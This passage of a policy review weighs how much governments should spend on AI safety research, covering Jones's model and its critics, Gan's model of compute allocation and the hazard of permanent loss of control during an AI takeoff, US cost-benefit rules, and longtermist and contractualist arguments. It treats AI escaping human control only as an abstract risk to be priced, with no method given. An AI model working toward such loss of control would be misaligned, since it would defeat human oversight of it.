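Chevalier's evidence is spending on asteroid defence. She estimates that American work since 2015 has halved the risk from asteroids that could destroy the United States or a large part of it. Over ten years, that lowers each American's risk of death by about 1.2 in 100,000. Using a generous estimate of 3 billion dollars for the total cost, the country paid about 750,000 dollars for each expected death it prevented. The comparable figure in Jones's model is 7.5 million dollars. If Chevalier's figure replaced his, the best level of spending at baseline would be zero, even before any correction of the units.

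The asteroid budget shows what governments have been willing to pay, which is different from what they ought to pay. Chevalier grants that Jones may have the right standard for spending, but suggests that voters may find it hard to judge very small probabilities. If so, the asteroid budget is a mistake, and copying it would repeat the mistake.

Chevalier also objects that other countries can leave the cost of preventing extinction to the United States, and could even respond to American restraint by developing AI faster, which would undo part of the benefit. The model doesn't account for either response because it has only one decision-maker.

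Lashkari questions whether mitigation can be separated from slowing AI down, noting that most of the measures Bengio and colleagues proposed would affect the pace of development. In *I think we will be ok*, Gans goes further. He regards a drastic slowdown as the only known method of dealing with superintelligent AI, and says it will not happen because AI is too valuable. Contrary to Gans's claim, technical safety research is another method, though nobody has shown that it would work on a superintelligent system.

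If slowing AI development is the main remedy, it means giving up some economic growth. Jones's 2025 model cannot account for that loss because it takes income growth as given. He studied the tradeoff separately in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024). In that model, a society decides whether to use an AI that would raise growth to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone. The society accepts a 33 percent risk under one common assumption about the value of extra income, but only 2 percent or less if extra income loses its value faster.

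Other objections concern the probability. Lashkari asks whether surveys of AI researchers overstate it, and whether a government that doesn't know the odds should prepare for the worst plausible case instead of an average one, which would raise spending. He also notes that people learn about a danger as it develops, so a government can adjust its budget later, whereas the country in Jones's model commits for the whole period. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes work such as Jones's for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. Anyone who doubts that can enter a lower risk in the model, and below the break-even level the best amount to spend is zero.

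Neither Chevalier nor Lashkari raises the mismatch of units. Jones published a version of the paper as a book chapter in 2025, and in its abstract he still supports spending at least 1 percent of GDP in most cases. In his 2026 slides, he concedes that the quick argument from the value of life ignores effectiveness, and refers to the paper for that. The slides do not cover the asteroid comparison or the problem of other countries.

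### Who should give up the computing power?

A regulator could increase safety research at no cost to the treasury by requiring an AI company to use more of its chips for it. The company would have to take those chips from other uses. In a November 2026 working paper, Gan compares taking them from customers with taking them from research that makes AI more capable.

His model covers one company during what he calls a takeoff period. It begins when AI can do a programmer's work and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 50 percent of the computing power going to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The danger is that people lose control of AI for good. At any moment the hazard, meaning the chance per month that this happens, is

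λ = (*h* + *k* × pace) × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of running models at their current level of capability for another month, and *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger model. The stock of safety knowledge, *S*, reduces every later hazard by the same proportion, so knowledge gained early protects more of the period. If *H* is the total hazard over the period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*).

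Taking chips from customers gives them slower or fewer answers for a while but doesn't delay the development of AI. Taking chips from capability research delays each new level of AI, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also keeps the company at each dangerous level for longer. In Gan's baseline, the benefit of the extra time outweighs the longer exposure, and a chip taken from capability research reduces the hazard by 25 percent more than one taken from customers.

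But the delay costs customers too. They wait longer for better models, and also for the chips that capability research will no longer need once the takeoff is over. How much that second delay costs depends on whether customers could use those chips. Gan works out how much hazard each source removes for every unit of service that customers lose:

| Share of chips serving customers after the takeoff | Chips from customers | Chips from capability research |
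|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

Customers and capability research are equally good sources when customers would get 63.5 percent of the chips after the takeoff. At that share, finishing the takeoff improves customers' service by 34 percent. Customers are the better source if their share would be higher, but capability research should also contribute if it would be lower.

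The threshold depends on how much the regulator lets customers lose. As they lose more, the chips they still have become more valuable, and capability research becomes the better source sooner. The threshold also depends on how much the company already spends on capability research, since a small cut delays a large programme only slightly. Gan cites Anthropic's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, capability research is the better source even if customers could use every chip taken from it.

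In Gan's main comparison, customers lose 11.5 percent of the service they would have had during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. If the company does most of the extra safety computing early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. In both cases the total hazard is roughly halved. Also allowing cuts to capability research improves the result by less than one percentage point.

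Gan says his figures describe a scenario and do not estimate the probability of catastrophe. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development, and he uses 25 percent as a lower alternative. The fall in risk also depends on how productive he assumes safety research to be, which he set so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. His baseline also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does and that safety knowledge never goes out of date.

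If safety research were a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research would no longer have an advantage in reducing the hazard, because the company would spend more months in danger and learn little during them. Gan's model can help a regulator that already believes safety research works decide where the computing for it should come from. Like Jones's model, it needs an outside estimate of how well the research works.

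## Government cost-benefit analysis applied to catastrophes

A US agency that wanted money for AI safety research would propose one programme at a stated cost and try to show the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that its benefits exceed that cost. It would not have to find the best possible budget, as Jones tries to do. Shulman and Thornley apply this cost-benefit test to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and conclude that the government should pay for it. AI accounts for about 3 percent of the package's cost.

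### How an agency would test a programme

OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992) sets out the government's cost-benefit test. An agency estimates a programme's expected benefits and costs in dollars, discounts both to present value, and subtracts the costs from the benefits. If the result is positive, the programme is generally worth having. Agencies must follow these rules in any analysis they send OMB to support a budget or legislative proposal, though Congress can fund a programme without such an analysis.

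The agency has to explain why the government should pay for the programme, and OMB accepts providing a public good as a reason. The agency can count only the benefits the programme adds, so if companies cut their own safety research in response to public grants, it has to subtract the value of the lost research. It should also compare programmes of different sizes, which makes it harder to hide a weak component in a strong programme.

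The main result of an agency's cost-benefit analysis covers benefits to US citizens, and the agency reports effects abroad separately. The main result therefore leaves out most victims of a global catastrophe. The package that Shulman and Thornley describe would prevent about 181,500 expected deaths in the United States and about 5 million worldwide. They see a case for counting foreigners too, and point out that the Biden administration did so when it estimated the harm from carbon emissions.

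### The discount rates and value of life now in force

The discounting rules have changed twice since 2023. In November of that year, the Biden administration replaced Circular A-94 and Circular A-4, its counterpart for regulations. The new A-4 replaced the discount rates of 3 and 7 percent with a rate of 2 percent, falling to 1.1 percent for effects from 2164, according to the National Law Review.

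Experts disagreed about the change. The official announcement, available from the American Economic Association, quotes a group of economists who expected the new discounting rules to "substantially improve US regulatory analysis". But most of the peer reviewers who commented on the draft thought the new approach to discounting was ill-advised, according to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025).

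President Trump's Executive Order 14192 reinstated the 2003 version of Circular A-4 in early 2025, as the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains. In April 2025, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) reinstated the 1992 version of Circular A-94. The table shows what applies in late 2026.

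| Purpose | Guidance | Figure in force |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a spending programme, such as research grants | Circular A-94 (1992) | 7% a year after inflation, plus other rates as a check |
| Judging a regulation, such as compulsory testing | Circular A-4 (2003) | 3% and 7% a year |
| Finding the cheapest way to reach a chosen goal within ten years | Appendix C to A-94 (2026) | 1.6% a year after inflation |
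| Valuing one expected death prevented | Department of Transportation | $14.2 million |

The 1.6 percent figure is the interest rate, after inflation, that the Treasury expects to pay on ten-year borrowing. OMB (2026) rules it out as a discount rate for benefit-cost analysis of public investment, so an agency could not use it to show that AI safety research is worth the money. Once the government had decided how far to reduce the risk, the agency could use the rate to find the cheapest way to do so.

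The $14.2 million figure comes from the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department last updated in March 2026. The department's figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices and incomes. Other agencies set their own values, which tend to be similar. For 2021, Shulman and Thornley give about $12.2 million for the Environmental Protection Agency and $12.1 million for the Department of Health and Human Services, compared with $11.8 million for Transportation.

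An agency may also decline to put a money value on health. In January 2026, EPA stopped doing so when it sets limits on air pollution (Feldscher, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, 2026). EPA argued that the dollar figures had conveyed more certainty than warranted, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). The decision does not bind the Commerce Department, but an official who applied EPA's standard to AI safety research would not put a dollar value on its benefits either, because scientists have far less data on deaths from AI than on deaths from dirty air.

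### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley take their risk estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17 percent risk of global catastrophe over the century, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant.

They judge that their package would lower the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of the total. To show that this is plausible, they imagine a huge number of worlds like ours that differ only in the things we are unsure about. The claim is that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one world in a thousand. They then calculate what that is worth:

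1. A global catastrophe kills at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At 7 million dollars each, the low end of the Transportation Department's range for 2021, those lives are worth 1.27 trillion dollars.
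4. Discounted at 7 percent for ten years, 1.27 trillion becomes 1.27 trillion/1.07^10, or 646 billion.
5. The package costs less than 400 billion, so the benefits are at least 1.6 times the cost.

Shulman and Thornley make cautious assumptions. They use a low value of life and a high discount rate, and assume that the government pays the full cost now but gets the full benefit only at the end of the decade. They think a cut in catastrophic risk of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits come to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

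A method from health policy gives a narrower margin. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, a 0.1-point cut in risk is worth $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. American researchers often use a threshold of $50,000, which would halve the benefit to $206 billion, less than the package costs. Shulman and Thornley reply that the lower threshold dates from the mid-1990s and that nobody has adjusted it for inflation or rising incomes.

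They also calculate that if the package prevented a catastrophe in 2035, about 80 percent of the American life-years saved would belong to people already alive in 2025. Those people's share of the benefit is 517 billion dollars, so on these assumptions the package's benefits exceed its cost even if the government gives no weight to anyone born later.

Richard Posner, an American judge, made a similar case in his 2004 book on catastrophes, which Shulman and Thornley cite as a precedent for this use of cost-benefit analysis. They criticise Jason Matheny's 2007 paper on human extinction for estimating cost-effectiveness on longtermist assumptions but then applying thresholds designed for ordinary government programmes. If governments funded everything that passed such a test, they would spend more than most citizens would accept.

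### Smaller risk cuts and lower rates

The table shows the value of the package for different cuts in risk. The first column of results uses the original assumptions, and the last uses the value of life and main discount rate that apply in late 2026.

| Cut in ten-year risk | $7 million a life, 7% rate | $7 million a life, 3% rate | $14.2 million a life, 7% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | $3,230 billion | $4,730 billion | $6,550 billion |
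| 0.1 points | $646 billion | $945 billion | $1,310 billion |
| 0.05 points | $323 billion | $473 billion | $655 billion |
| 0.01 points | $65 billion | $95 billion | $131 billion |
| Break-even at a cost of $400 billion | 0.062 points | 0.042 points | 0.031 points |

Under the original assumptions, the package fails if the true cut is 0.05 points rather than the assumed 0.1. With the current value of life, it passes at about a third of the assumed cut, although an agency would also have to update the costs. A cut of 0.01 points fails in every column.

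Lowering the discount rate from 7 to 3 percent raises the benefits by less than half, and even that effect depends on paying all the costs at the start and receiving all the benefits at the end. If both were spread evenly over the decade, discounting would reduce them equally, and the benefits would be about 3.2 times the costs at any rate. The dispute over federal discount rates therefore matters much less here than the guess about how much the package would reduce the risk.

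### AI's share of the package

Shulman and Thornley reach their total for the decade by adding up these items:

| Item | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biodefence in the Biden administration's 2023 budget request, extended to ten years | $176.4 billion |
| A national network that monitors water for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
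| Measures against nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | Up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

Nearly 94 percent of the package would go to protection against biological threats. Shulman and Thornley argue that this part can be justified without counting the benefit of preventing a global catastrophe. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. The biological measures cost about $30 billion a year. Almost the whole package could therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI spending achieved nothing.

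The paper does not divide the 0.1-point reduction in risk among the items. If each item's share matched its cost, AI spending would cut the risk by 0.003 points, which is worth $20 billion, or twice what it costs. If the shares instead matched Ord's risk estimates, AI spending would account for more than half of the reduction, worth about $360 billion. There is no evidence that a dollar for AI safety does as much good as a dollar for monitoring water, as the first method assumes, or that 3 percent of the money produces more than half of the reduction, as the second assumes.

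But on the original assumptions, 10 billion dollars of AI spending would need to lower the risk of global catastrophe by only 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000, to break even. That is equivalent to preventing about 2,800 expected American deaths. The table applies the same calculation to other budgets. Its last column assumes that the ten-year risk from AI is 1 percent, close to what Ord's estimate implies.

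| Spending over ten years | Break-even cut in risk | Share of a 1% risk it must remove |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (CAISI's current budget) | 1 in 6.5 million | 0.0015% |
| $1 billion (Obernolte's figure for CAISI) | 1 in 650,000 | 0.015% |
| $10 billion (Shulman and Thornley's upper figure) | 1 in 65,000 | 0.15% |
| $3.1 trillion (1% of GDP a year) | 1 in 210 | 48% |

If a life is valued at 14.2 million dollars, each programme would have to achieve only about half as much. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year would still have to remove nearly a quarter of the risk, but on Jones's baseline curve it would remove about 3 percent. Standard cost-benefit analysis can therefore easily support a budget a hundred times CAISI's, but it gives little support to spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

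A hypothetical example shows what removing 0.15 percent of the risk might take. Suppose that spending 10 billion dollars has a 10 percent chance of producing a real advance, that developers would have a 30 percent chance of adopting it, and that adoption would remove 5 percent of the risk. The expected reduction is 0.1 × 0.3 × 5%, or 0.15 percent of the risk. Anyone who accepts the estimate of a 1 percent risk and thinks AI safety research has better odds than these should support the spending.

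Because the threshold is so low, small harms also matter. If the research sped up AI development enough to add a 1 in 65,000 chance of catastrophe, it would have to prevent twice as much risk to break even. Safety researchers are also scarce, so the last billion spent might reduce risk very little, and the agency would need to assess smaller budgets as well.

### Can the value of a statistical life cover the death of most people?

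The risk reduction in Shulman and Thornley's calculation is small enough for the value of a statistical life (VSL) to apply. A reduction of 0.055 percentage points over a decade is about 1 in 18,000 a year, as small as the job risks used to estimate the VSL. At the VSL, the reduction is worth $3,850 per person for the whole decade before discounting, which most Americans could afford.

Deaths in a catastrophe are different, however, because they would all happen together. A roofer who accepts a small risk of a fall in return for higher pay expects his family and country to carry on without him. The value of a statistical life (VSL) does not show how much more he would pay to prevent a disaster that would kill them too.

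Shulman and Thornley think the right value is probably higher than for traffic deaths. The EPA and the British Treasury have recommended valuing protection from cancer more highly than protection from accidents, because dying of cancer tends to be more unpleasant, and the same could be said of starving in a nuclear winter. Chevalier's low figure for asteroid defence suggests a lower value, but it reflects past budgets rather than citizens' willingness to pay.

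The value of a statistical life (VSL) becomes unusable when it is applied to a disaster itself instead of to a small change in the disaster's probability. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) convert deaths into lost consumption of goods and services. Using a VSL of six times lifetime consumption, they treat a disaster that kills a certain share of the population as equal to everyone losing five times that share of their consumption. A plague that killed 5 percent of people would be as bad as losing a quarter of all consumption. For a disaster that killed five-ninths of humanity, the same rule gives an impossible loss of 278 percent.

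### Calculations built on guesses

Ord's 10 percent estimate for AI is the product of two guesses, a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20 percent chance that such AI would destroy humanity's long-term potential. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three. They also acknowledge that most of the danger from AI and pandemics may lie beyond the next ten years, which would reduce the benefits of acting now, though they expect people to be better prepared by then.

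They reply that the estimates don't have to be accurate, because a risk often only has to exceed some low value for the spending to be worthwhile. This argument works well for AI spending, which is cheap. If the ten-year risk from AI were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, 10 billion dollars would have to remove 1.5 percent of that risk to break even. That is a larger share than would be needed at 1 percent, but research might still achieve it.

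The reply is weaker when applied to the whole package. If the total risk of catastrophe were a tenth of what Shulman and Thornley assume, the package would have to remove more than half of it to achieve the same 0.1-percentage-point cut. Few people would expect vaccines, water monitoring and some research grants to reduce the risk that much. The case for the biological measures would then have to rely on the argument from Covid-19, which uses the observed frequency of pandemics, and there is no comparable record for AI.

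### Why catastrophes cannot be valued one at a time

Martin and Pindyck raise a deeper objection to the way economists usually assess catastrophes. If a society faces five catastrophes and preventing each one is worth more than it costs, ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies that the society should prevent all five. Martin and Pindyck show that it may be better to prevent only three, and not always the three with the highest benefit-cost ratios.

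Their simplest example has two disasters that will certainly happen at a known future date unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption at that date, so both together would cut it to a quarter. Preventing a disaster costs 35 percent of consumption both now and at the later date. People value an extra dollar four times as much when their consumption halves, as Jones also assumes. With consumption set at 1 today, welfare is −1/(consumption now) − 1/(consumption later), and values closer to zero are better.

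| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Preventing either of the two disasters alone passes the cost-benefit test, because people would give up as much as 40 percent of their consumption to prevent it and doing so costs only 35 percent. But the best choice is to prevent just one. After paying to prevent the first, people are poorer today, so a further sacrifice hurts more. Their future is also better, so preventing the second disaster helps them less. They would now give up only 33 percent of what they have left. In total, they would give up 60 percent to prevent both disasters, rather than the sum of 80 percent.

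The same example shows that other dangers can make a disaster more worth preventing. People would give up 33 percent of their consumption to avoid it if it were the only threat, but 40 percent if the other disaster were also coming and nobody planned to stop it. So an analysis that considers AI alone may undervalue preventing the first disaster and overvalue preventing all of them.

Martin and Pindyck apply their method to a major virus outbreak, a climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Preventing each one on its own is worth more than it costs, but preventing all seven is not the best policy. Under the assumption used in the example, society should prevent all but the climate catastrophe and earthquakes. If people instead value an extra dollar sixteen times as much when their consumption halves, society should prevent the climate catastrophe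 but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The climate catastrophe becomes a higher priority because it is unlikely in any given year but would do great damage, and such dangers matter more to a society that dreads large losses. An AI catastrophe would probably become a higher priority too. Martin and Pindyck call their figures speculative and largely illustrative, so the list should not guide actual budgets.

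Few policies prevent a catastrophe completely, and AI safety research certainly would not. Martin and Pindyck find that their main results still hold when society can choose how far to reduce each risk. They also allow for a policy that works against two dangers at once. For example, testing whether an AI model helps people build biological weapons reduces the risk from both pandemics and AI. An agency that judged pandemic and AI programmes separately could miss part of the benefit or count it twice.

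The objection matters little for small programmes. Martin and Pindyck accept that the ordinary rule works when projects are very small compared with the economy and there are not too many of them. Ten billion dollars over a decade is about 0.003 percent of US GDP a year, and even Shulman and Thornley's full 400 billion is about 0.13 percent. A government can judge programmes of that size one by one without much error. The seven projects in the longer example cost between 1 and 4 percent of consumption each, which is closer to the scale that Jones recommends for AI. At that scale, a government would have to consider AI, pandemics and nuclear war together when deciding how much to spend on each.

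## Philosophical arguments about duties to present and future people

Shulman and Thornley's case for spending on AI safety rests mostly on the lives of people alive today. A government may have to spend far more if it also has duties to people who might live thousands of years from now. But if people in urgent need have a stronger claim to the money than people who face a small risk, it may have to spend less.

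### The argument for strong longtermism

Humanity has about 5,000 years of recorded history behind it. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, note that it would have more than 200,000 years left if it lasted as long as a typical mammal species, and that Earth may stay habitable for another billion. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, reports that they put the expected number of future people at 100 trillion or more, even on very conservative assumptions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

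1. The expected number of future people is far larger than the number alive today.
2. A person's well-being counts equally whenever that person lives.
3. People today can make the far future go better, for instance by lowering the risk of extinction.
4. The value of an action is the good it would do in each possible outcome, weighted by the probability of that outcome.
5. Conclusion about value: in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are the ones that are best for the far future, and most of the good they do lies there.
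6. When very much is at stake, people ought to choose one of the best options if it costs them comparatively little and breaks no serious moral rule.
7. Conclusion about duty: in those decisions, people ought to do what is best for the far future.

Thornley's *Summary* treats the paper's conclusions about value and duty as separate versions of strong longtermism. Someone can accept the conclusion about value and still reject the one about duty.

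In an earlier draft, *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill say the crucial claim is that people can influence the far future. Extinction is the usual example because it is permanent. Toby Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley use, puts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, with AI as the largest source. The draft also assumes total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being. Greaves and MacAskill say they make this assumption mainly for simplicity, and that plausible alternatives are unlikely to undermine the argument.

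The step from an outcome's value to a duty to pursue it is less demanding than it may seem. *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* calls the principle behind this step extremely modest, since it applies only when the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) rely on the same condition in *The moral case for long-term thinking*, arguing that people must take up longtermist work because its benefits are large and it requires little sacrifice from them.

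### What it would ask of a government

A government that acted only on the claim about value would have almost no upper limit on its spending. If it valued each of 100 trillion future lives at 10 million dollars, without discounting, it should be willing to pay a trillion dollars to cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion, because that would save 100,000 future lives in expectation. In the cost-benefit calculation based on American lives, spending 10 billion dollars was justified only if it cut the risk by at least 1 in 65,000.

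Shulman and Thornley describe what such a policy might look like. The government could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from dangerous technologies, even those that pose only a very small risk. It could build underground colonies whose residents live cut off from the world and train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes, especially on consumption, and cut Social Security, many kinds of medical care, parks and the arts. Very cautious regulation could also deprive people of new medicines.

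Shulman and Thornley conclude that the longtermist argument "overshoots", because it was meant to support better protection against catastrophes but ends up supporting extreme sacrifice. Greaves and MacAskill's principle about duty does not clearly require such sacrifice, because losing a pension or medical treatment is more than a minor loss. The evidence for longtermism is also limited to current levels of spending. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, note that the standard case concerns the present marginal value of reducing a small set of risks. That case may hold for the next billion dollars of spending but not for the thousandth billion.

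### If later centuries stay dangerous

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts most longtermist assumptions for the sake of argument but disputes the calculations based on them. In *High risk, low reward*, he shows that preventing human extinction this century is worth much less if humanity will probably die out soon afterwards.

Let *v* be the value of one century of human life and *r* the risk of extinction in every century. If humanity survives this century, it gains the century itself and whatever it can expect afterwards, which together are worth *v*/*r*. Take a risk of 20 percent per century:

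1. Surviving this century is worth *v*/0.2, or five centuries of human life.
2. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth lowers it from 20 to 18 percent.
3. That cut is worth 0.02 × 5*v*, or 0.1*v*, a tenth of a century.

If the risk is 2 percent per century, survival is worth 50 centuries, but cutting the risk by a tenth lowers it by only 0.2 percentage points, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. A higher estimate of the risk therefore does not make it more valuable to remove a given fraction of it. A cut of one percentage point is worth only a tenth as much when the risk is 20 percent as when it is 2 percent.

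Longtermists who think the risk is high can avoid this result if the risk will soon fall, a claim Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth under different assumptions about later centuries.

| Risk of extinction per century | Value of the cut, in centuries of human life |
|---|---|
| 20% for ever | 0.1 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 1% | 1.6 |
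| 20% for ten centuries, then 0.1% | 2.8 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.1% | 16 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% | 160 |

Thorstad compares humanity to a person with a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, she has a 64 percent chance of surviving and should spend heavily on protection. If it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

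Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the risk to drop so far. Humanity may grow wiser, but nobody has explained how that would make extinction hundreds of times less likely. Economic growth may lead societies to buy more safety, but it also brings new technology, which is the source of most of the danger. A colony on Mars would help against asteroids but hardly at all against a hostile AI. However, Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period by helping people manage other risks. Since that is one of the main hopes for advanced AI, his objection is incomplete where AI is concerned.

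Uncertainty about extinction risk also favours the longtermists. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, compares the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1 percent a year with Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this is at least ten times too high. Humanity can expect another 1,000 years if the yearly risk is 0.1 percent, and 10,000 if it is 0.01 percent. Someone who finds both figures equally credible should expect 5,500 years, the same as under a constant yearly risk of about 0.018 percent. The lower estimate dominates the average because it implies a much longer future.

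The same reasoning applies to the table. Someone who gave the most favourable case only a 1 percent chance, and otherwise expected a permanent 20 percent risk, would value the cut at 1.7 centuries instead of 0.1. But nearly all of that value would come from a scenario she thinks is very unlikely, and many people are reluctant to base large decisions on such scenarios. Thorstad (2024) also argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that three common errors inflate longtermist calculations, and that correcting them might weaken the case for reducing existential risk.

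The dispute matters less when the budget is modest. Even if the risk is constant, a programme that removed a thousandth of this century's danger would be worth a thousandth of a century, or about five weeks, of life for everyone on Earth. At 10 billion dollars, it would cost little more than a dollar per person. Thorstad himself allows that some measures may be worth their cost for the sake of living people alone. His objection undermines the argument for nearly unlimited spending, but is compatible with governments spending much more than they do now.

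### People who may never exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. A child who is never conceived has no life that could go badly, so failing to create her wrongs no one. Many people also believe it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but suffering. Philosophers call this pair of beliefs the Asymmetry. If it is right, most of the 100 trillion lives in the longtermist calculation should be left out, because no one has a duty to create them.

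The strongest evidence against the person-affecting view is how people react to extinction. Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone, and thought the second would be many times worse. At today's population, the second war would kill about 83 million more people than the first. On a person-affecting view, those deaths account for most of the difference. Anyone who shares Parfit's reaction must think something else is also lost, such as the lives of later generations or the survival of human culture.

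Surveys suggest that many people do not have a settled opinion. Shulman and Thornley cite a study in which 23 percent of participants judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share was 50 percent among people asked to consider the long-term consequences, and 77 percent among those asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. In another survey, participants tended to think it good to create happy people. These answers show that the person-affecting view is less obvious to the public than to some philosophers, but the first study's results varied so much between versions of the question that it is hard to base policy on any one of them.

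Longtermists can also avoid the issue. According to Southan's (2022) *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, Greaves and MacAskill argue that people today could improve the lives of a large future population instead of adding to it. One example would be preventing AI from leaving humanity alive but permanently powerless.

Defenders of the person-affecting view can answer this too, by pointing to the non-identity problem. A major decision about AI would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few generations it would change who exists. People living in the worse future could not say that a different decision would have given them better lives, because they would not have been born if it had been made. This argument would excuse almost any damage to the distant future so long as the people affected still had lives worth living. Many philosophers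 take this as a reason to reject the person-affecting view.

The person-affecting view makes less difference to AI safety research than this debate suggests. An AI catastrophe in the next few decades would kill billions of people who already exist, and most of the benefit in Shulman and Thornley's calculation goes to Americans alive today. Timing does matter under this view, because research that could only prevent a disaster in 2150 would save almost nobody alive today, and a government that owed nothing to possible people would have little reason to pay for it.

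### Strong claims against small risks

Contractualists object to longtermism even if future people count as much as present people. Under contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, an action is right if it follows a principle that no one could reasonably reject. Each person may object only to what the principle would do to her, and nobody may add up the objections of different people. A bystander must therefore stop a train to save an unconscious man on the track, however many passengers will be late.

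Curran applies this to AI. A philanthropist can fund either treatment for ten patients who will otherwise die or AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk that AI kills all 100 million people in a country, which saves 50 lives in expectation. But it improves each person's chance of survival by only 1 in 2 million. None of these people has as strong an objection as a patient facing certain death, so the philanthropist must treat the patients.

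If each person faces a separate risk, Curran accepts that fifty victims have as strong a claim as ten patients, even if nobody knows yet who the victims are, because about 100 of the 100 million people would die without the research and only about 50 with it. But with the risk from AI, either everyone dies or nobody does, and the research would most likely make no difference. The philanthropist therefore could not tell the patients that saving them would mean letting fifty other people die.

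Some contractualists allow people's claims to be added together when they are similar in strength, so that saving ten people from paralysis might outweigh saving one from death. Curran argues that claims based on very small risks still should not be added up this way. A man who sees a child choking on the other side of a road ought to cross it, even if there is a tiny chance that a car will kill him. If he may not put his own tiny risk ahead of the child's life, she reasons, the same risk to each of millions of people should not count against saving the child either.

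*If Contractualism, Then AMF* turns this approach into a rule for spending. A contractualist should try to satisfy the most relevant moral claims per dollar, weighted by their strength, rather than do the most expected good per dollar. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets.

But a theory that always favours the patient is hard to reconcile with ordinary public safety measures. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, imagines a volcano with a 0.05 percent chance of killing all 10 million people in a city. A government can either remove the danger or pay for one sick man's treatment. Protecting the city would save 5,000 lives in expectation, yet her argument seems to require treating the man. She agrees that this would be hard to accept and offers two ways to avoid the conclusion.

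The government could justify its disaster programme as a whole. Any one volcano will probably not erupt, but a programme covering floods, earthquakes and volcanoes across a country will almost certainly save someone. Curran concedes that this leaves problems. A programme with a 70 percent chance of saving lives also seems worthwhile, though that is well short of certainty, and a useless project could go unnoticed in a good programme.

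Her other suggestion depends on why the chance of saving lives is low. Engineers know how to build houses that withstand earthquakes and are unsure only whether an earthquake will come, so the longer the houses stand, the more likely they are to save lives. With long-term catastrophes, she argues, it is uncertain whether the measures work at all, and waiting longer does not remove that uncertainty.

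AI safety research falls on both sides of this line. Nobody knows whether current research would prevent an AI system from taking control, and even Shulman and Thornley claim only a 1-in-1,000 chance that their whole package prevents a global catastrophe within a decade. Smaller accidents are much more likely, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought a serious one would probably happen by 2050. A contractualist could support research that reliably reduces such accidents, and any protection against larger disasters would be an additional benefit.

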